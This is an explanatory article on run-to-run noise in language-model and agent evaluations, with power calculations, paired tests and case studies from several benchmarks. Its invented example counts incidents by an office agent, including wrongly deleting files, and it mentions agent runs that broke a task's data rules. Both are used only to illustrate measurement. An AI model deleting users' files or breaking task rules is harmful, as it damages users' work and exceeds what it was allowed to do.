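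Rounding probably also affects generated text at temperatures above zero, because it shifts the probabilities from which the program draws tokens. But it probably adds little variation between runs when each run uses a new seed. Random choices already make such runs diverge after a few tokens, and small shifts in the probabilities, in either direction, should barely increase the spread of their results.

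Choosing a particular batch size does not reliably reduce run-to-run variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The experiments are not directly comparable, because one changed the rest of the questions in the batch and the other changed the number of processors.

### Sixty thousand attempts at programming tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much the scores of whole agents vary between runs. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for programming) and Devstral-2, a larger programming model from the French company Mistral. Each model worked in two surrounding programs, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified,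 for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average share of tasks solved and the run-to-run standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Model and program | Recommended temperature | Result | Result at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
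| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. An engineer who ran it once, changed the prompt in a way that had no effect, and ran it again could have reported an improvement of five points.

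Most of the spread comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome depends on the attempt for 37.4% of the tasks. The standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.5 points. It would be 2.1 points if all the tasks were equally hard.

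Temperature zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons, and the standard deviation was higher in four. These results give evaluators no reason to expect more stable scores at temperature zero. They are also only weak evidence that it makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value.

For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero also lowered the average, from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. The 11-point drop in nano-agent is about 25 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The averages of the other two models changed by at most 1.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. The drop could also have occurred because greedy decoding tends to make models repeat themselves, and the experiment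 doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Temperature is therefore part of the method being evaluated. An evaluator who sets it to zero to get steadier results may be testing a noticeably worse agent than the one people use, and the results may be no steadier.

### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared transcripts of runs on the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore delayed the split by only a sentence or two, in transcripts that can run to many thousands of tokens.

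In one case, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a list. In two runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class that handles pages, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run looked only in a file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent later broke the program by inserting its new code in the wrong place, and the attempt failed. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

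This case shows that two greedy runs can start identically and end in opposite results, though the wording at token 94 may not have caused the failure. The unsuccessful run had found the right file and went wrong only in a later edit, after many other tokens had differed. Measuring the effect of token 94 would require restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the pass rates, much as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 run from a fixed point.

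Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more between runs, because small differences have more time to grow. That is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark and didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

### Differences that don't come from decoding

An agent's runs could differ even if the model always wrote the same text for the same input. Hydari and Iqbal group the sources of variation by the part of the system where they arise. The table adapts their list and adds graders.

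| Source | What can change between runs | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Retrieved documents, stored memories, available tools | Save the full input and reuse it |
| Surrounding program | Retries, time limits, handling of malformed responses | Keep the version and the limits fixed |
| Tools and environment | Web pages, databases, files, the clock | Restore a saved copy before each run |
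| Hosted endpoint | Model version, hardware, server software | Request a fixed model version and alternate the methods |
| Grader | Judgements by people or language models, unreliable automated tests | Grade the same transcript several times |

Timing can affect the result even when the model generates the same tokens. An agent with a one-hour limit completes fewer steps on a busy server than on an idle one, so it has less opportunity to solve the task or to cause incidents.

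Replaying recorded tool responses is a common way to hold the environment fixed, but once a run diverges from the original, the agent may soon make a request that has no recorded response. A saved copy of the whole environment avoids this problem because it can respond to any request.

A change at a hosted endpoint is harder to notice. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that providers may replace a model without notice and keep its name. OpenAI attaches an identifier to its responses that helps customers track such changes. An update that arrives between the base model's runs and method B's affects all of method B's runs in the same way. More runs of method B would then make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error caused by the update. Alternating runs of the base model and method B spreads the effect of an update over both.

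Graders can create differences between runs that were equally good. If a language model counts the incidents, its decoding is usually stochastic too, so it may count three incidents in a transcript the first time and two the next. Grading each transcript several times shows how much of the spread comes from the grader, and costs much less than running the agent again.

### Should inference be deterministic?

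Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should find and fix the causes of differing outputs instead of accepting them as normal. On a deterministic system, a changed output means something in the system has changed, and an engineer can replay a failure exactly.

The lab also shows that identical arithmetic helps reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The software that generates the outputs and the software that updates the model usually round numbers differently, so the model in effect learns from the outputs of a slightly different model. In the lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the two computations matched to the last bit or the lab applied a standard statistical correction.

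Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that a language model defines a distribution over possible responses and that one reproducible response hides the rest. They report that evaluations based on a single deterministic response underestimated how often models fail when a prompt's wording changes, and missed rare but dangerous responses that appeared only when the researchers sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts.

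Suppose an office agent wrongly deletes files in 2% of runs at the temperature its users have chosen. On a deterministic system, greedy runs would delete the files either every time or never, so they can't reveal the 2% rate. Fifty sampled runs have a 64% chance of including at least one deletion, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because deterministic arithmetic doesn't require temperature zero. On a server that always adds numbers in the same order, an evaluator can give 50 runs 50 different seeds, get 50 different transcripts and later replay any of them exactly. The objection from Joshi and colleagues is strong against evaluations that rely on one greedy response, but much weaker against reproducible sampling. They call identical outputs extremely valuable for debugging and some audits, but as a general goal they prefer repeated evaluations to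 give the same distribution of results, even if individual responses differ, which is what a comparison of incident rates needs.

Determinism can also make a chance difference between methods look certain. Suppose that every greedy run of the base model has exactly 3 incidents and every greedy run of method B has exactly 1, so the standard deviation is zero for both. If method B consists of an extra sentence in the prompt, that sentence changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it, and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Another sentence with the same meaning might have led to 4 incidents. Repeating the greedy runs doesn't reveal this variation, so evaluators would have to vary the seed at a temperature above zero, or vary the wording, to see how much the count can change.

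### Three runs of an unchanged model

In the invented example, the base model had 3, 1 and 2 incidents across three runs with the same model, prompt and tools. The gap of two incidents between the first and second runs therefore arose without any change of method. This makes the base model's spread a natural reference for judging the other methods, although three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

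The engineers can't tell from the three counts where the variation came from. It could have started with a random token in the first sentence, a slow server or an inconsistent grader. The spread includes only what varied during testing. Three runs on the same afternoon, with the same copy of the company's files, leave out the effects of next week's model update and of differences between companies' files.

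## Can the base model's own spread serve as the yardstick?

A simple way to judge a method is to check whether its result falls outside the base model's range, but with only three base runs, this *range rule* raises far too many false alarms. Its advantages are that it needs no formula and compares each method with variation that the engineers measured. In the invented example, the unchanged base model had between 1 and 3 incidents per run. Method A averaged 1.33, which is inside that range, and method B averaged 0.33, which is outside, so by this rule only method B makes a difference.

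### How often the range rule is wrong

Suppose a method has no effect and scores are continuous, so two runs never tie. Engineers run the base model three times and the method once. All four runs come from the same distribution, so the method's run has a 1/4 chance of being the highest and a 1/4 chance of being the lowest. It therefore falls outside the range of the base runs half the time.

With m base runs, the probability is 2/(m + 1), so it takes 39 base runs to bring it down to 5%. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as the runs are independent.

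The range of three runs contains half of all future runs on average, but any particular range may contain much more or less. It has a 16% chance of containing less than a quarter of them, and a less than 1% chance of containing 95% or more.

The rule does worse when engineers try several methods. If they run five useless methods once each and compare them with three base runs, there is a 5/8 (63%) chance that at least one useless method beats every base run, because each of the eight runs is equally likely to be the best.

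A stricter version requires three runs of the method, with all three better than every base run or all three worse. As in the permutation test, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs, and two of them meet this requirement, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. It is 5% if the engineers decide beforehand to count only improvements. But this version misses many real improvements. If scores follow a normal distribution and the method raises the average by one run-to-run standard deviation, its three runs beat all three base runs only 26% of the time.

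Some evaluators may prefer to draw error bars of one or two standard deviations around the base model's average. The table gives the false-alarm rates for normally distributed scores when both the average and the standard deviation come from three base runs.

| Rule for calling a method different | One new run | Average of three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range of the base runs | 50% | 37% |
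| More than 1 standard deviation from the base average | 48% | 35% |
| More than 2 standard deviations | 23% | 13% |
| More than 3 standard deviations | 12% | 7% |

If the engineers knew the true average and standard deviation, a single run would land more than two standard deviations from the average 5% of the time. If they estimate both from three runs, this happens 23% of the time.

Incident counts can tie, which makes false alarms rarer. If two equal methods have Poisson counts with a mean of 2 per run, a single new run falls outside the range of three base runs 33% of the time, and the average of three new runs does so 32% of the time. Complete separation, where all three new runs are above or all three are below every base run, happens in about 5% of comparisons. Method B's average lies outside the base model's range, but that alone is weak evidence because about one in three methods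 with no effect would pass the same check. Method B fails the stricter test of complete separation because it and the base model each had a run with 1 incident.

### What two or three runs reveal about the standard deviation

The rules based on standard deviations fail because three runs give a very poor estimate of one. For n normally distributed scores with sample standard deviation s and true standard deviation σ, the quantity

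(n − 1) × s² / σ²

follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the middle 95% of its values lie between 0.0506 and 7.38. Solving for σ gives limits of s × √(2/7.38) = 0.52s and s × √(2/0.0506) = 6.3s. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could be anywhere from half a point to more than 6 points.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
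|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 52 | 0.84 to 1.24 |

The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because a few runs can land close together by luck. The estimate falls below half the true value 22% of the time with three runs and 38% of the time with two. An evaluator who gets such a low estimate can mistake ordinary variation for a real effect.

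Claims that one method is more consistent than another are just as unreliable. If two methods are equally noisy and each is run three times, one will have a sample standard deviation at least twice the other's 40% of the time.

The *t-distribution* takes this uncertainty into account. For normal data, a single new run must lie about 5 sample standard deviations from the average of three base runs before p falls below 0.05. With two base runs, the distance is almost 16. The base model averaged 2 incidents with a sample standard deviation of 1, so a new run would have to fall below −3 or above 7. Even zero incidents would lie well inside that interval, so no method could show an improvement by this standard.

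The exact test for counts avoids this problem because it takes the standard deviation from the Poisson formula instead of estimating it from the runs. That is a large advantage with so little data, but the test can't be used for continuous scores.

### The same task, scored at 0.80 and 0.10

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the spread of three runs can be. It tested agents on 106 office tasks in business software, which the agents operated through a web browser. In one task, the agent had to approve an expense claim, record the bill and its payment in an accounting program, and log the work in a third program. The score was the weighted share of checks that the result passed. Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same initial state before every run.

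| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The conclusion depends on which model serves as the base. With Qwen as the base model, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.80, so neither of the other models would count as different. With Doubao, the range is a single value, so both of the other models would count as different.

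Shi and colleagues suggest that Doubao's identical scores indicate a deterministic failure. That may be right, but three runs are weak evidence for it. If Gemini has a two-thirds chance of scoring 0.10 on this task, the rate in its three runs, it would score 0.10 three times in a row 30% of the time. These runs also don't show that Qwen is better than Gemini. A permutation test gives p = 0.70, because 14 of the 20 ways to divide the six scores produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

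The normal formulas don't apply here either, because these scores fall into two groups, near 0.10 and near 0.75, with nothing in between. An agent that goes wrong early may never recover. On another task, about a personnel complaint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.214, 0.679 and 0.000.

Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so their scores may vary more than those of most tasks. The average over the whole benchmark also varies much less than the score on a single task. Qwen's three scores on the expense claim have a standard deviation of 0.38. If all 106 tasks varied that much, independently, their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.38/√106 ≈ 0.04.

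### A noise estimate from two runs

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) used the difference between two identical runs as a yardstick. The study is about routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Fourteen models answered the same 294 questions twice, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Between the two runs, 221 of the 4,116 results (5.37%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

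Lee called a difference in accuracy resolved only if it exceeded both this 5.37% and a second, smaller reference value. A simple table that assigns a model to each type of question and language answered 262 questions correctly in both runs, compared with 245 for the best single model. This 17-question lead is 5.78% of the total, so it only just passes. Lee acknowledges that the 5.37% was estimated from two runs and that an estimate of 5.78% or more would have reversed the conclusion.

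The small number of runs is a weakness, and the 5.37% is also the wrong measure, because it is the share of individual results that changed, while the comparison is between total scores. Of the 221 changes, 115 were from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so they largely cancelled out. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the least stable of the 14 models, lost 16 correct answers in the second run and gained 16 others. Its total didn't change, so a standard deviation estimated from its two totals would be zero.

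Lee's own figures give a better estimate. The variance estimated from two runs is half the squared difference between them. The 14 models' totals changed by 0 to 9 questions between runs, and the squares of these changes sum to 245. The average variance is therefore 245/(2 × 14) = 8.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 questions, or 1 percentage point.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3 ≈ 4.2 questions. Two single runs therefore need to differ by about 1.96 × 4.2 ≈ 8 questions, or 2.8 points, to rule out noise at the usual 5% significance level. That threshold is about half of Lee's yardstick, and a lead of 17 questions is well above it. The more serious doubt about that lead, which Lee also raises, is that Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions on which it was then scored.

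Combining the models doesn't remove every weakness of a two-run design. If the service hosting the models performed poorly during one run, all 14 totals could have shifted together. Lee notes that two runs can't distinguish such a shift from ordinary variation.

### Pooling many configurations

The standard remedy when each configuration has only a few runs is *pooling*, which means averaging variances over several configurations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, used it for a benchmark in which models count objects in pictures that invite a particular mistake, such as a picture of six bottles in packaging printed with the number 24. They tested six models on three versions of each question and ran each of these 18 combinations, or cells, three times.

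Each cell contributes two degrees of freedom, which is too few to be useful alone, but together they provide 36. The pooled standard deviation is 0.70 percentage points. If all the cells have the same true noise, its 95% interval is 0.57 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval from any one cell. The smallest gap that Zhang and colleagues treat as real is

1.96 × √2 × 0.70 ≈ 1.93 points

The 1.93-point threshold is for comparing two single runs. Most of the reported results are averages of three runs, for which the threshold would be 1.93/√3 ≈ 1.1 points, so using 1.93 throughout is cautious.

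Pooling assumes that the cells are about equally noisy, but Zhang and colleagues warn that these are not, and write that the spread differs by a factor of thirteen between cells. Their table shows a factor of more than thirty. The gap between the best and worst run is 0.07 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition and 2.52 points for Kimi K3 in another.

These ratios are weaker evidence against the method than they appear, because standard deviations estimated from three runs vary so much that large ratios are common. If all 18 cells had the same true standard deviation and normally distributed scores, the largest estimate would typically be about nine times the smallest. A ratio of thirteen or more would occur 30% of the time, and a ratio above thirty about 7% of the time. The table is therefore only modest evidence that the cells' true standard deviations differ.

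Kimi K3, however, looks noisier than the rest. Its three cells have a pooled standard deviation of 1.09 points, compared with 0.59 for the other 15 cells. If 1.09 is correct, two single runs of Kimi K3 would differ by more than 1.93 points about 21% of the time, so the shared threshold would produce four times as many false alarms for that model as intended. Zhang and colleagues advise against judging it on a single run.

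Evaluators should therefore pool configurations that are likely to have similar noise, such as several prompts for the same model on the same tasks. They also can't apply the 0.70-point figure to a different benchmark. It comes from 1,586 picture questions, which the models mostly answered directly, and a benchmark with fewer tasks or with long agent runs could be much noisier.

### Fifty-two runs per pairing

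Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided the problem by running each configuration many times. Their experiment on predicting late flights consisted of 584 runs in three studies. The first used 116 runs to try six agents with several models, usually three times per pairing. The second ran three of those agents with two models, 52 times per pairing. The third ran the same three agents 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of the two models.

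The score ranges from 0.5 for a program that guesses to 1 for a perfect one. The program the agents had to improve scored 0.7148. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored every finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen, so the scoring added an error of only about 0.0005.

In the second study, the median pairing had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Comparing this range with a standard deviation understates how much larger the noise is than the differences between pairings. The standard deviation of the six averages is 0.0036, about a third of the run-to-run figure.

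With 52 runs per pairing, the researchers could check how often a smaller comparison would have misled them. They compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one pairing with the average of every possible set of three from another pairing on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the two pairings, while a coin toss would favour it 50% of the time.

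The normal distribution gives nearly the same figures. The widest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, and those agents had standard deviations of 0.0125 and 0.0096. The difference between their three-run averages has a standard deviation of √((0.0125² + 0.0096²)/3) = 0.0091. A true gap of 0.0053 is 0.58 standard deviations, so the weaker agent gets the higher average 28% of the time.

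The 44% at the other end comes from two agents whose averages differed by just 0.0015, with a standard error of 0.0023. Even 52 runs don't establish which of the two is better, so some of the results counted as wrong may have been right.

The first study had only three runs of each agent. For each model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka divided the gap between the best and worst agents' averages by the typical gap between the best and worst runs of a single agent. With six equally good agents, this ratio would be about 0.9. It was between 1.0 and 1.3 for four of the six models, so most of the apparent ranking could have been noise. For the other two it was 1.9 and 3.0, in each case because of one agent that had used little of its computing budget. Three runs can therefore be enough to reveal an agent that behaves very differently, but they aren't enough to rank the others.

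The yardstick also depends on whether it includes runs that broke the task's data rules. Including the ten such runs raises the second study's median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133. In the worst pairing, 5 of 52 runs broke the rules, so a set of three runs would include at least one of them about 26% of the time. That one run could account for most of the observed spread, so evaluators need to decide whether to exclude such runs before they see the result of the comparison.

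Choosing the best run can also create an apparent improvement. Keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the spread between the six pairings. This is a sensible way to get a better program, but anyone who compares a new method's best run with the base model's average will see a gain of about this size even if the method does nothing.

### A real difference can be smaller than the spread

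The third study shows the opposite error. GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than the smaller model, a gap of less than one run-to-run standard deviation. Most of its runs fell within the smaller model's range, so the range rule would usually have indicated no difference. But the gain was 7.1 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The run-to-run standard deviation describes how far single runs stray from their average. The average itself becomes more precise with more runs. If both models have the same standard deviation σ and n runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

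σ × √(2/n)

With about 50 runs from each of three agents, n is close to 150, so the standard error is only about an eighth of σ. But with one run per model, the noise is larger than the gain, and the smaller model would come out ahead 28% of the time. A result inside the base model's spread therefore doesn't show that a method has no effect.

Part of the gain may come from a change at the hosting service, because the two models ran on consecutive days. A comparison in the first study, where the two models' runs overlapped in time, found a similar gain of 0.0075, but it had only eight runs of one model and nine of the other.

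All 584 runs worked on one task with a continuous score, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka caution that the sizes of the effects may not hold elsewhere. The sizes changed even when the same programs predicted flights from the following year. The run-to-run standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairings to 0.0021, although the runs still varied more than the pairings.

The standard deviations of the six pairings ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125, about as close together as 52 runs each would produce if the pairings were equally noisy. In that experiment, one pairing's spread could reasonably serve as a yardstick for another. This doesn't work for incident counts, because their standard deviation depends on the rate. If the base model averages 2 incidents per run and method B averages 0.33, their Poisson standard deviations are 1.41 and 0.58. The base model's spread, even if measured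 perfectly, would overstate method B's by more than a factor of two.

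## How many runs would settle a difference?

With three runs per method, engineers will usually miss even a halving of the incident rate. If the base model averages 2 incidents per run and a method cuts that to 1, they need about 24 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the change.

### Power

*Power* is the probability that a planned comparison detects a difference of a stated size. Suppose the rates observed in the invented office agent example were the true ones, 2 incidents per run for the base model and 0.33 for method B. The expected totals over three runs are then 6 and 1. Adding up the Poisson probabilities of all pairs of totals that reach p < 0.05 in the exact test gives a power of 0.31, so the engineers would miss this large improvement about two times in three.

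If method B only halved the rate, power would be 9%. At these small totals, a result is significant only if the observed reduction is about two thirds or more (15 against 5, for example), so nearly all significant results would overstate the true reduction of 50%.

### How many runs for counts

Suppose that each method has n runs and that the true rates are λ₁ and λ₂ per run. The average of n Poisson counts has variance λ/n. The difference between the two averages has an expected value of λ₁ − λ₂ and a standard error of

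√((λ₁ + λ₂) / n)

For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Chance will push it below its expected value in half of all comparisons, but by more than 0.84 standard errors in only 20%. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 (before rounding) gives 7.85, and solving for n gives

runs per method ≈ 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

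Detecting a fall from 2 incidents per run to 1 requires 7.85 × 3 / 1² ≈ 24 runs of each method. Detecting a fall from 6 to 3 requires 7.85 × 9 / 3² ≈ 8 runs of each.

In both cases the method halves the rate, so the comparison needs about 47 expected incidents for the base model. In general, if the method's rate is r times the base model's, that number is 7.85 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)², however the engineers divide the incidents into runs.

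| True reduction | Expected events, base model | Runs per method at 2 events per run | Runs per method at 6 events per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 83% | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 8 |
| 25% | 220 | 110 | 37 |
| 10% | 1,491 | 746 | 249 |

The formula treats counts as normally distributed, but its results are close to those of the exact test even when counts are small. With seven runs per method and true rates of 2 and 0.33 per run, the exact test has 81% power. For a halving with 47 expected events, the exact test has about 76% power, so it needs a few more events.

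Clustering raises all these figures in proportion to the variance. The earlier example, with clusters of one and five, had an inflation factor of 4.3, which would raise the 24 runs to about 102.

The engineers should use the smallest reduction that would change their decision in the formula, rather than method B's observed 83% reduction, which rests on only seven incidents. They should take the base model's rate from earlier runs if they have any.

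### How many runs for scores

For continuous scores with a run-to-run standard deviation of sd, the difference between two averages has variance 2 × sd²/n. The same reasoning gives

runs per method ≈ 16 × sd² / gap²

because 2 × 7.85 ≈ 16. Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula, without rounding to 16, to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives their results for 80% power at the 5% level.

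| True gain | sd = 0.7 points | sd = 1.5 points | sd = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Running each of two agents 36 times means 72 passes through the benchmark, or about 15 billion tokens at the average use in that experiment. Few groups can afford that to confirm a one-point gain.

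The entries of one run are possible only because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which can't be calculated from a single run. If it is 1.5 points, two single runs differ significantly when they are more than 1.96 × √2 × 1.5 ≈ 4.2 points apart, and a true gain of 10 points will almost always produce such a gap. Without earlier runs of similar agents on the same benchmark, the evaluator has no basis for the 4.2-point threshold.

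Two runs of each agent are not much better. According to the table, they are enough to detect a gain of 5 points when the standard deviation is 1.5. But if the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from those same four runs, a t-test requires a gap of 4.3 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, and power falls from over 80% to about 45%. A third run of each agent brings power back above 80%. At nine runs of each agent, the loss of power is small, and one extra run of each makes up for it.

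### A better estimate from the same runs

Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation much more precisely from individual task results than from run totals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating each task's variance over repeated runs. If task results are independent within a run, the variance of the score over N tasks is the sum of these variances divided by N².

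With three pass-or-fail runs, a task that the agent solves once or twice has a sample variance of 1/3, and a task that it solves every time or never has a variance of zero. If 150 of 500 tasks have mixed results, the run-to-run standard deviation of the overall pass rate is √(150/3)/500, or 1.4 percentage points.

Wang simulated 100 tasks with five runs each, where every result was a coin toss. Variance estimates from the five run totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the task results, so their typical error was about 22 times as large. Estimates from the task results don't capture problems that affect a whole run, such as a slow server that lowers its results. If the totals vary far more than the task results suggest, that is a reason to look for such a problem.

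### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Some tasks are harder than others for every agent, so if two methods attempt different tasks, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. When both attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract one method's result from the other's on each task, and the shared difficulty cancels out. Statisticians have long used such *paired* comparisons, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for using them in language model evaluations.

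For two results A and B on the same task, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same tasks. Pairing then gives a smaller variance than the sum of the two separate variances, without extra runs.

Suppose the engineers in the invented example also run the base model and method B once on each of the same 40 office tasks, and record which tasks the agent completes without an incident.

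| | Method B completes | Method B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completes | 16 | 1 |
| Base model fails | 8 | 15 |

Method B completes 24 tasks and the base model completes 17. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.18. The *sign test* uses only the nine tasks on which the methods differ, of which method B completes eight. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039.

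Pairing also reduces the standard error. Without it, the difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 11.0 points and a 95% interval of −4 to 39. The differences per task are +1 for eight tasks, −1 for one and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval of 4 to 31. The engineers would need about 100 tasks for each method to get this precision without pairing.

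With only one attempt per task, chance in that attempt still affects each measured difference. In Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks after a single run. One task, with a gap of 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. After three runs of each configuration, that task showed no difference, and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. Jarmak averaged the three runs on each task before the test, which left five paired differences.

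Wang gives typical figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. "Averaging" here means averaging many answers to each problem.

| Comparison | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 2 to 4 points |

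Either step alone helps only moderately, because the other source of noise remains. In a second example, Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task (p = 0.09) and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model (p = 0.0005).

Evaluators with no repeated runs can use Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on comparisons of many pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two single runs is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the pass rate and N is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so two single runs need to differ by about 4.4 points, or two standard errors.

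### More runs or more tasks?

As with the GAIA questions, the answer depends on whether the claim is about tasks of this kind or only about the tasks at hand. *Data noise* comes from which tasks happened to be in the sample, and *prediction noise* from the varying results of repeated attempts at one task (both terms are Wang's). With N tasks and K runs of each method, Miller gives the variance of a paired difference as

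(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / N

Here ω² is the variance between tasks of the true difference between the methods, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated attempts by each method. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 2.80 times the square root of this expression.

More runs reduce only the last two terms, while more tasks reduce all three. Miller's example assumes that each model's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and that the two models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.5. This gives σ² = 1/6 for each model. Miller puts ω² at 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, the value used in the table.

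| Tasks | Runs per method | Detectable gap, for tasks of this kind | Detectable gap, for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 12.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 198 | 2 | 10.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 198 | 10 | 6.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | 5.7 points | 0 |
| 396 | 1 | 9.1 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |

If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, adding new tasks is better than repeating the same ones, as long as it takes no more resources. Ten runs of 198 tasks and one run of 1,980 tasks both take 1,980 attempts per method, but the smallest detectable gap is 6.8 points with the first design and 4.1 with the second. With only 198 tasks, it stays at 5.7 points or more however many times they are repeated.

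Adding runs is better than adding tasks when the claim is only about the tasks at hand, or when new tasks are hard to make and prediction noise dominates. The power table of Bjarnason and colleagues applies to the first case, because its standard deviations come from repeated runs of the same 500 tasks. Nine runs can therefore establish a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but not on programming tasks in general.

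New tasks must also be independent of the existing ones. Miller found that on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent. On DROP, where many questions share a text passage, the ratio was three.

### Which kind of noise is larger?

Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise. In the training comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so repeated runs are very effective at reducing the total noise.

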